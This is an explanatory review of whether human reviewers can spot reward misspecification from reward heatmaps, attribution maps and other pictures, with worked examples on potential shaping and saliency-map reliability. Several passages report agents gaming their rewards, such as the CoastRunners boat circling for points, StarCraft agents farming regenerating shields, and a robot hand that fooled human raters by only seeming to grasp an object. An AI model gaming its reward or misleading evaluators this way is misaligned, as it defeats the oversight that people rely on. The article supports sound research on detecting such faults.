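# Can human reviewers detect reward misspecification from visual summaries?

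## Reward functions, their faults and the pictures reviewers see

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and after each step a rule called the reward function gives it a number. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a large total. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and what people want, so the agent can score well while behaving in a way that nobody intended. One proposed check is to draw the reward function as a picture, such as a heatmap or a plot of reward over time, and ask a human reviewer whether anything looks wrong. How well this works depends heavily on the type of fault and the picture the reviewer sees.

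### Rewards, policies and discounting

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative reward for breaking the mug. In the standard vocabulary, set out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the robot starts in a state, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy.

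Most algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The agent therefore maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and prefers rewards that come soon. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 0.90. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 that the agent can collect on every step forever is worth as much in total as a single immediate reward of 10, but a reviewer would barely see the 0.1 on a colour scale that runs up to 10.

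Some reward functions are short formulas that engineers write by hand. In *Interactive Reward Tuning*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) teach a simulated walker to do the splits by rewarding a weighted sum of four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straightness of the legs and straightness of the torso. A reviewer can read such a formula directly. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) lists this as the most direct option, though it may be infeasible when people cannot interpret the features, as in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

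The harder case is the reward model, a reward function that a computer learns from data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. Someone compares pairs of behaviour clips, A and B, and says which is better. The model adds up its predicted reward over each clip to get a total, r, and the probability that B wins is exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). A clip whose total is one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the stated preferences. Developers use reward models to shape today's chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper *reward-lens* (2026), which covers software for inspecting such models, points out that a reward model outputs a single number, whereas a chatbot chooses from a whole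 vocabulary.

A learned reward function can contain errors that nobody wrote into it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a hypothetical car that learns its reward function by observing human drivers. Whenever a driver brakes, an indicator lights up on the dashboard, and the system learns to assign positive reward to braking when the indicator is on. The light accompanies good braking throughout the data, but it is not the reason drivers brake, and a policy that pursued this reward would probably be unsafe. The example comes from work on imitation by de Haan and colleagues. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) recounts that, in this work, a model that could see the dashboard learned to brake only when the light was on and still achieved a low training error.

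### What counts as misspecified

Misspecification can be defined as a distance from the "true" reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports a definition of this type from Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward function hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, start from the user's expectations instead. An expectation is a limit on how often the agent should be in certain states, with later visits discounted. For example, "never enter this state" sets the frequency to zero, and "reach that one" requires it to be above zero. Given their beliefs about the agent and its environment, the user picks a reward function that should produce behaviour that meets every expectation. The reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the real environment violates at least one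 expectation.

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches will reward the agent for pressing the wrong one. They use this case to prove that sometimes no reward function can both satisfy the user, given what the user believes, and work in reality. A reviewer who shares the supervisor's mistaken belief could therefore study an accurate picture of the reward function and judge the function correct.

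The definition is strict in that a single bad optimal policy makes a reward function misspecified, even if training would in practice settle on a harmless one. But it centres on the user's expectations, and a reviewer has little else to compare a picture with.

### Three kinds of fault

A missing concern is something people care about that the reward function leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives the example of an agent rewarded only for moving a box, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the problem recurs with everything the designer did not think of. Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as implicitly expressing indifference to the rest of the environment. A map has no separate colour for indifference, so the reviewer has to notice that something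 is absent.

A spurious feature is one that correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it, like the brake indicator. Tien and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In nearly all their training clips, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. By that measure, moving the spoon behind the patient's head is better than feeding the patient. The model still ranked 97.6% of unseen test pairs correctly, which is a good reason to want a check beyond test accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions a more familiar case from language models, in which the reward model associates verbosity with quality and the chatbot learns to write long explanations.

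An exploitable quirk arises when some detail of the environment lets an agent exploit a reward that looks sensible. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the in-game score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the course, but scored on average 20% more than human players. In a combat benchmark based on StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate, so they learned to let the enemy recover and then damage the shields again. Dharna and colleagues conclude that one must analyse the reward function together with the entire environment. A picture that accurately marked every target in CoastRunners as worth points would have looked fine to a reviewer.

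The categories overlap at the edges (the feeding robot exploits its spurious feature, after all), but they ask different things of a reviewer.

### Why look at the reward at all

A reviewer could instead train an agent on the reward function and watch what it does. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, give two main reasons not to rely on this. Training can take a lot of computation in a complex environment, which makes it slow to compare several candidate rewards. Bad behavior is also ambiguous, because it may come from a faulty reward function or from failed training. They add that people often want a reward function that carries over to new environments, and nobody can train and test an agent in all of them.

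Michaud and colleagues also conjecture that goals tend to be simpler than the means of reaching them. A passenger on the way to the airport may know where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the driver's turns. If that holds for AI systems, reward functions should stay comparatively readable while policies grow more complicated.

Watching the agent can also mislead reviewers. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgements of video clips and placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to grasp it. But anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat go round in circles would have seen the problem at once. Behaviour looks like the better evidence for exploitable quirks, and the case for inspecting the reward is strongest where training is costly or the bad behaviour would appear only after deployment.

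Reward functions can also be compared automatically. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance between two reward functions that can be computed without a trained policy. But using it to find faults requires a correct reward function to compare against. People mostly learn rewards from data because they don't have one, so they still need human judgement.

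### How the pictures work

A reward heatmap colours each state or transition by its reward. Jenner and Gleave draw theirs for a gridworld, a toy environment of 10 by 10 squares. Each square contains a circle, coloured by the reward for staying put, and four triangles, coloured by the reward for leaving in each direction. The software evaluates the reward function on every possible transition and colours about 500 shapes. This completeness is a major advantage, but it is possible only because the gridworld is so small.

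For larger inputs, such as camera images, researchers use attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which mark the parts of one particular input that most affect the output. The simplest is the gradient map, which shows the derivative of the reward with respect to each input, meaning how much the reward would change if that input changed very slightly. If the car's reward were 0.9 × (indicator light) + 0.1 × (obstacle ahead), the derivatives would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the light would show up nine times as strongly as the obstacle. An image has one derivative per pixel. Tien and colleagues instead draw the map over named quantities, such as the gap between a robot's hand and its target along one axis, which a reviewer can more easily check against common sense. In a neural network, the derivative describes the reward only near the given input and may be quite different elsewhere.

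An occlusion map measures how the output responds to a visible change in the image instead of a tiny one. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the version that Michaud and colleagues later applied to reward models. The software makes a blurred copy of the image and blends it into the original around one point, so that only that region loses detail. It runs the model on both versions, takes half the squared difference between the outputs, and repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, which means 256 blurs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. It then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the frame and displays it as a coloured overlay. Greydanus and colleagues prefer this to gradients because a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, whereas a blur adds uncertainty about where something is. Michaud and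 colleagues use gradients when the inputs are largely independent of one another and blurring when the relevant objects are blocks of pixels. Squaring the difference discards its sign, so the overlay shows that a region matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

Reward bars split an agent's overall estimate of an action by reward type. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a strategy game with six reward types, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and trained a separate network to predict each. The viewer sees six bars for every available action, which add up to the agent's overall estimate. The researchers told participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score. Because the bars show expected future reward under the agent's own policy, they can look wrong even when the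 reward function is sound. In this game, the bars for friendly damage were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, which the researchers traced to the training algorithm, not the reward function. Shi and colleagues' tool also has bar charts, but they show the immediate reward at a chosen moment.

A reward-over-time plot is a line chart of the reward at each step of a recorded run. Jenner and Gleave use it for mountain car, a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, because the task has infinitely many possible transitions and a heatmap can't show them all. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed lay users a similar plot of the reward an agent expects on each of its next 40 steps, along with an attribution map of what most influenced the agent's next action. Both the plot and the map depict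 a trained agent, so evidence from them bears less directly on reward inspection than evidence from pictures of the reward function itself.

### From picture to verdict

A reviewer can detect a fault only if it appears in the picture and the reviewer notices it and judges it correctly. In the car example, a reward-over-time plot of ordinary driving would not show the fault, because the light and good braking coincide and the reward would rise at all the right moments. An attribution map of a frame that includes the dashboard would probably show it as a small bright patch over the indicator. A reviewer might overlook the patch while studying the road, or see it and decide that a system learning to brake should attend to the brake light.

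Research on X-ray reading provides a precedent for the last two steps. The review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes how Kundel and colleagues tracked clinicians' eyes during searches for lung nodules. They sorted the misses into search errors (the eyes never landed on the nodule), recognition errors (the eyes landed on it briefly and moved on) and decision errors (the eyes lingered on it, but the clinician still did not report it). *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the shares as about 30%, 25% and 45%, respectively.

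A check can be poor even if each step has a decent success rate, because the rates multiply. In an invented example, 80% of faults leave a visible trace, reviewers notice half of those traces, and they judge three quarters of what they notice correctly. They therefore catch 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%, of the faults.

The hit rate, or detection rate, is the share of faulty models that reviewers flag. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound models that they flag as faulty, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that each observer sets a criterion, a level of evidence at which they say yes, and can shift it according to the payoffs. A more lenient criterion raises both rates, so researchers combine the two into measures of sensitivity. Reviewers may well flag sound models, because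 reward functions that look very different can lead to the same best behaviour, as with a transformation called potential shaping.

Prevalence is the share of reviewed models that are faulty, and it affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose reviewers have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and they inspect 1,000 models. If half are faulty, they flag 400 faulty models and 100 sound ones, so four in five flags are correct. If only 50 are faulty, they flag 40 faulty models and 190 sound ones, so about one in six flags is correct. Experimenters who plant faults in models so that they know the right answer also choose the prevalence, but developers who review real reward models usually have no idea what it is.

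## What the pictures can show before anyone reads them

Researchers can study whether a fault is visible in a picture without recruiting any reviewers. For reward heatmaps, they can use algebra to work out which differences between two maps affect an agent's behaviour. For attribution maps, they can experiment on neural networks whose behaviour they already know. Both methods show limits on what even a careful reviewer could achieve, but neither produces a detection rate.

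### Potential shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are best. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and replaces the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

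r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves.

These additions cancel over a run. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting for the one-step delay. The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. If the run ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) is left. If it never ends, the final term shrinks towards zero, provided the potentials are bounded. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return (the discounted total) by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

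According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds however inaccurate the potential is, and even if it changes during training. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one assumes more about the environment, any change to the reward function other than potential-based shaping may lead to worse policies. The only exceptions are rescaling all rewards by a positive factor and shifting them by a constant.

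### A false alarm and a missed fault

In a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, an agent earns 1 for entering C, where the episode ends, and nothing for any other move. The discount factor γ is 0.9. With shaping potentials of 0, 2 and 0 added, moving from A to B earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and moving from B to C earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1. On a heatmap with blue for reward and red for punishment, the move into C, the goal, would be red.

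A reviewer would have good reason to flag this map, but it would be a false alarm. The return from A is 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9, the same as before shaping. The agent gains nothing by moving back and forth between A and B to collect the 1.8 repeatedly, because the move back earns −2, and 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. It also gains nothing by stopping at B, because waiting there earns −0.2 per step, a discounted total of −2, while finishing from B earns −1.

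This becomes a real fault if the designer sets the potentials to 0, 0 and −2, which breaks the rule that the final state must have a potential of zero. Entering C then earns 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −0.8, so the agent does best by never finishing.

| Reward function | A to B | B to C | Return from A if the agent finishes | Best return from A if it never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
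| Shaped (0, 2, 0) | 1.8 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Faulty (0, 0, −2) | 0 | −0.8 | −0.72 | 0 |

The goal appears slightly deeper red in the harmless map than in the faulty one. Reviewers may well see maps like these, because people who train agents tend to reward gradual progress as well as final success. Jenner and Gleave make this point and expect rewards learned from human feedback to contain some shaping.

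The opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. Suppose an agent can either finish its task, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or repeat a minor action that earns 0.2 each time. On a heatmap, the minor action is a pale tint beside a strongly coloured goal, as a small bonus should be. But with γ at 0.9, repeating it forever returns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, twice the value of the goal, so the best policy is never to finish. Seven repetitions are enough to exceed the value of the goal. In general, repeating an action forever is worth more than a one-off reward if each repetition earns more than (1 − γ) times the one-off reward.

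*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts two cases from the 1990s in which rewards produced unintended behavior. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles and never arrived. Ng and colleagues trace bugs of this type to bonuses that don't come from a potential function. A potential-based bonus would have taken reward away when the bicycle moved away from the goal, so riding in circles would have earned it nothing overall.

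The discounted sum of the rewards along a route distinguishes the harmless map from the harmful one. A heatmap shows each transition separately, so the reviewer has to work out the sum. On a grid with about 500 coloured shapes, nobody can do this by eye for more than a few routes.

### Drawing a simpler equivalent

Jenner and Gleave propose using the cancellation to help the reviewer. Shaping produces a family of reward functions that rank policies identically, so their software searches that family for the one that is easiest to read and draws it instead. It starts with the reward function under review, adds a potential, and adjusts the potential by gradient descent to minimise a loss. The method only needs to evaluate the reward function, so it works on any reward model.

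The cost function is a proxy for readability, and Jenner and Gleave tried two types. The sparse cost is the average absolute reward over all transitions, which favours maps where most shapes are blank. The smooth cost is the average absolute difference between one reward and the next, which favours plots where a reviewer can follow a trend. They also tested logarithmic versions of both. They don't think any single cost captures readability, so they suggest giving the reviewer several versions to choose from.

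The simplest version of the missed fault above would become visible under the sparse cost. If the state where the agent chooses between finishing and repeating has a potential of 1, finishing earns 1 − 1 = 0 and repeating earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 0.1. This potential gives the smallest total of absolute rewards, and it leaves repeating, the minor action, as the only coloured shape on the map.

Jenner and Gleave's tests went well when they started from a simple reward and disguised it with shaping. In one gridworld, the agent earned 1 at a goal square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. They shaped this reward with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials, which all made the map much harder to understand. In each case, the search recovered something close to a single coloured goal. In a second gridworld, the reward favoured a diagonal path to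 the goal, which shaping largely hid and the search made visible again.

For learned rewards, Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on synthetic data, either demonstrations from an expert policy or comparisons that a program made using the true reward. The gridworld maps from the comparison-trained models were still very noisy after the search. The search made the goal somewhat easier to make out, but they don't describe the maps as easy to understand either before or after it. The models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward. For mountain car, the search produced clearly simpler curves, though these were noisy too.

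When the search started from shaped versions of the true mountain car reward, it recovered simple curves without noise. Noise that remains in a learned reward after the search is therefore probably error rather than harmless shaping. But a reviewer can't tell from a noisy map whether the errors would change what the agent does, and if most learned rewards look noisy, the noise won't help reviewers separate sound models from faulty ones.

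The search could remove more noise if it used a larger family of equivalent rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. For example, if an action can lead to several next states, one can move reward between them as long as the average stays the same. This equivalence fails when the odds of reaching each state change, so the picture would not be a reliable guide to new environments. Even plain shaping, which preserves the best policies, can make them easier or harder for an agent to learn, so training on the original reward might produce different behaviour from training on the one in the picture.

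Jenner and Gleave judged readability from their own figures and reported no user study. They also knew the true reward, which makes it much easier to recognise in a picture. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents their work as the way to evaluate a reward model through readable pictures.

### Does an attribution map depend on the model?

A heatmap of a small gridworld shows the reward function exactly, whereas an attribution map is an estimate, and different attribution methods can produce very different maps of the same network. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. The results probably also apply to reward models that take camera images, because these are similar networks with a single output, and Michaud and colleagues applied standard attribution methods to them. Still, the experiments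 below are indirect evidence about reward functions.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until none of the learned weights remained. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map barely changes in these tests, it can't be much use for finding out what a network has learned.

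Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer, passed the weight-randomisation test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained model.

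Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from an all-black image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and the bird's outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. Yet the rank correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomised networks fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because the product is zero wherever the photograph is black, so the bird's shape shows through even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that an analyst could mistake such a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one, though they didn't test this on any analysts.

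Sundararajan and Taly defended attribution methods in *A Note about* (2018) by pointing out that the correlation test used absolute values. Later authors credit them with showing that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept. This is a fair defence of the method and agrees with the signed correlations in the original paper, but it would help reviewers only if the display showed the signs and they paid attention to colour as well as shape. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that every method it tested responded to randomised weights, except those that modify gradients during backpropagation.

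In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some of the failures stem from confounding introduced by the choice of tasks. They use simple tasks of their own to show that some of the conclusions may be due to the original tasks rather than the saliency methods. This seems plausible for handwritten digits on a black background, where a map has little to highlight besides the digit.

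Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps don't resemble each other. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output won't either, even after the upper layers are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also look similar before and after.

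Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the 30 regions that each map ranked highest in each of 1,000 photographs and measuring how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They conclude that randomisation works as a yes-or-no check but shouldn't be used to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative in practice.

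Even the yes-or-no verdict on whether a map changed can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map built into the network kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomisation, which suggests almost no change. But the overlap between the two versions' most highlighted tenth of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. These calculations can't determine which measure better predicts what a reviewer would notice.

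### Visible features and learned shortcuts

A reviewer is unlikely to be shown a network with random weights, so the more useful comparison is between a network that relies on a spurious feature and one that doesn't. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made this comparison with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some of which had a translucent watermark near the top. In the confounded setting, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training data, so it helped distinguish them. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. In the third setting, the training images had no watermarks.

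The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, with 0.5 for guessing. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 when the watermarks were balanced and 0.86 when there were none. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

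Clark and colleagues then ran every network on the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They drew attribution maps with five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three training settings, the ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it.

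The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% or 3%. So a reviewer who took a bright watermark as evidence of a shortcut would flag most of the sound networks along with most of the faulty ones.

The 3% figure applies only to the comparison between those two settings. Across all three, the training setting explained between 8% and 31% of the variance, but much of this arose because the networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most importance. A reviewer would therefore be most suspicious of the networks that could not have learned the shortcut.

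These results undercut a well-known success of LRP. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that the classifier relied on. Using the same LRP settings, Clark and colleagues found a similar highlight in both the confounded networks and the others. The 2019 diagnosis was correct, but the map alone was not enough to justify it.

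The methods seem to highlight the watermark mainly because it stands out visually. A plain edge filter, which uses no network, also gave the watermarked area much more weight when the watermark was present. Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding of brightness, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones without changing the image's content. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it, probably because these methods multiply by pixel values, which also kept the junco visible. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond more to its edges.

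In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the overall lightness of 30,000 images of animals and vehicles. The confounded networks again learned the shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes in lightness only in the confounded networks, as one would hope.

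Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of network with default settings, and they acknowledge that the animals may sometimes have received as much importance as the watermark. They also took absolute values, which is open to the objection Sundararajan and Taly raised in 2018. A watermark that consistently pushes the score towards "dog" might look different in a signed map from one that pushes in both directions. But many of the maps reviewers see are unsigned, including the occlusion maps Michaud and colleagues drew for reward models.

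Some highlights are also correct but still misleading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a small example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity of interest and d is a disturbance. The model recovers s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so both inputs have weights of equal size, even though x₂ contains no information about s. Similarly, the weight of an empty bowl contains no information about the amount of flour, but one has to subtract it from the total to weigh the flour. Researchers call such an input a suppressor. A reviewer who saw a suppressor highlighted in an attribution map would probably suspect a spurious feature, but stopping the model from using it would make the model worse. In the balanced setting, the cat and dog networks may have used the watermark as a suppressor.

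### Comparing maps by computer

The maps in Clark and colleagues' experiment showed slight signs of the shortcut. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, and the difference was statistically clear over thousands of images. A person looking at a single map has nothing to compare it with and would miss the difference, but software can compare many maps from several networks.

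Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues argue in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) for replacing image-by-image inspection with this kind of automated audit. They point out that inspection assumes people can see the shortcut. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, although the relevant features are hard for people to see.

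A follow-up paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), compares attribution maps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced, and one trained to predict the attribute itself. The software divides each map into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. It then removes whatever the balanced network's map can account for and checks whether the remainder resembles the attribute network's map. In principle, this deals with the watermark problem, because a feature that stands out only because it is visible should stand out in all three maps.

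The software also sorts the images into groups with similar patterns. On five image collections, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, the researchers used the error rates of these groups to pick out the riskiest fifth of a new set of images. That fifth contained far more than a fifth of the network's errors. Covering the regions that the maps linked to the shortcut narrowed the accuracy gap between subgroups for the chest X-ray networks but widened it for some others.

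*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a map can reflect what a network has learned. The researchers used a small patch as a shortcut for the category "dog", varied how common it was in the training data, and then added it to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, more of the most highlighted pixels fell inside it. The patch in the test images stayed the same, so its visibility alone can't explain the rise.

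These results suggest that attribution maps contain usable information about shortcuts. But Achara and colleagues' method requires a suspected attribute, labels for it, and a balanced set of training data, so a developer who can use it already knows what fault to look for.

### Problems with known answers

With photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network needs. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoided this problem by training networks on logic puzzles. Each puzzle combines a few inputs through AND, OR and XOR (exactly one input is true), and some include inputs that never affect the answer, so the researchers could work out which inputs were necessary in each case. They tested 14 attribution methods on 21 datasets, and for the main results they kept only networks that solved the puzzle perfectly.

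A map counted as a failure if it ranked any necessary input below the highest-ranked irrelevant one. Averaged over the datasets, with both answers weighted equally, the failure rate ranged from 26% for Integrated Gradients to 53% for one version of LRP. No method was reliable in any of the scenarios. The standard is strict, since a map with one misplaced input fails even though a reviewer might still get the gist from it. But the puzzles were tiny, and the networks had mastered them.

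XOR caused the most trouble. For example, a reward for keeping a lamp on at night and off during the day is 1 if exactly one of "lamp on" and "daylight" is true. Switching the lamp on is good or bad depending on the time, so one importance score per input can't express the rule, however accurately the software computes it. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scores for pairs of inputs, which would make the picture more complicated.

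Recognising an object in an ordinary image mostly means finding certain parts together (AND) in one of many possible positions (OR), and the presence of a dog rarely rules out a cat. This may be why attribution maps often locate objects reasonably well. Reward functions may not be so simple, because whether an action is desirable often depends on the circumstances.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular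 methods, have both properties.

A reward that depends on a single number x illustrates the problem. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 5 to equal the reward at 5 minus the reward at 0. Suppose the reward is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 by x = 2, and is flat after that. The score at 5 is 1, even though small changes to x there don't affect the reward. Suppose instead that the reward starts at 0, dips below 0, and is rising steeply back through 0 at x = 5. The score is then 0, even though small changes to x there affect the reward a lot.

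Bilodeau and colleagues show that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading such scores can guarantee better results than guessing whether the model is sensitive to a feature near a given input. Any rule's hit rate may be no higher than its false alarm rate. This is a worst-case result over all models the network could represent, and the scores may be more reliable on trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is often more reliable for questions about small changes but can be misleading about larger ones.

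Their alternative is to query the model directly by changing the suspected feature many times, leaving everything else alone, and recording the output. For the car that learned to reward braking when a dashboard indicator is on, a developer could switch the indicator off in recorded scenes and see whether the reward falls. Clark and colleagues' AUROC test similarly exposed the shortcut by changing where the watermarks appeared. Neither test requires anyone to interpret a picture, but someone has to think of the indicator or the watermark first. An attribution map might help someone find candidates, as it did for Lapuschkin and colleagues.

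## What researchers found when they inspected reward models

Researchers who inspected reward models found several faults that ordinary test scores had not revealed. In the most convincing cases, a picture led them to suspect a fault, and they then altered the model's input to check. But they usually knew the model's task well beforehand, and sometimes knew the correct reward function. Blinded reviewers, who don't know what fault to look for or whether there is one, may do worse.

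### A shortcut in a gridworld

Michaud and colleagues began with a gridworld of 11 by 11 greyscale pixels. At the start of each episode, a goal block appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent earned a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the steps of an expert policy and trained a neural network to predict the reward for each step from images taken before and after it. The network learned from the true reward values instead of human judgements, so one would expect it to have fewer errors than most reward models.

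The environment's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers that spot in the second. Michaud and colleagues drew gradient maps for six steps, and the gradients were far larger in the second image than in the first. This suggests that the network made little use of the first image, so it could hardly have been following the same rule as the code.

The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image and 1 if not. This works in the training environment because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it. To test the guess, they made images by hand that would never occur in the game.

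| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, one of which the agent reaches | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Large negative number |

The first two results matched the guess, and the third refined it. The output kept falling as the researchers added goal blocks, because the network had learned to penalise visible goals. The researchers could not have seen this from the gradient maps, which showed only the size of each gradient and not its sign.

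The maps surprised Michaud and colleagues because they knew how the code worked. A blinded reviewer might have thought it natural that a reward for reaching a goal depends on where the agent ends up.

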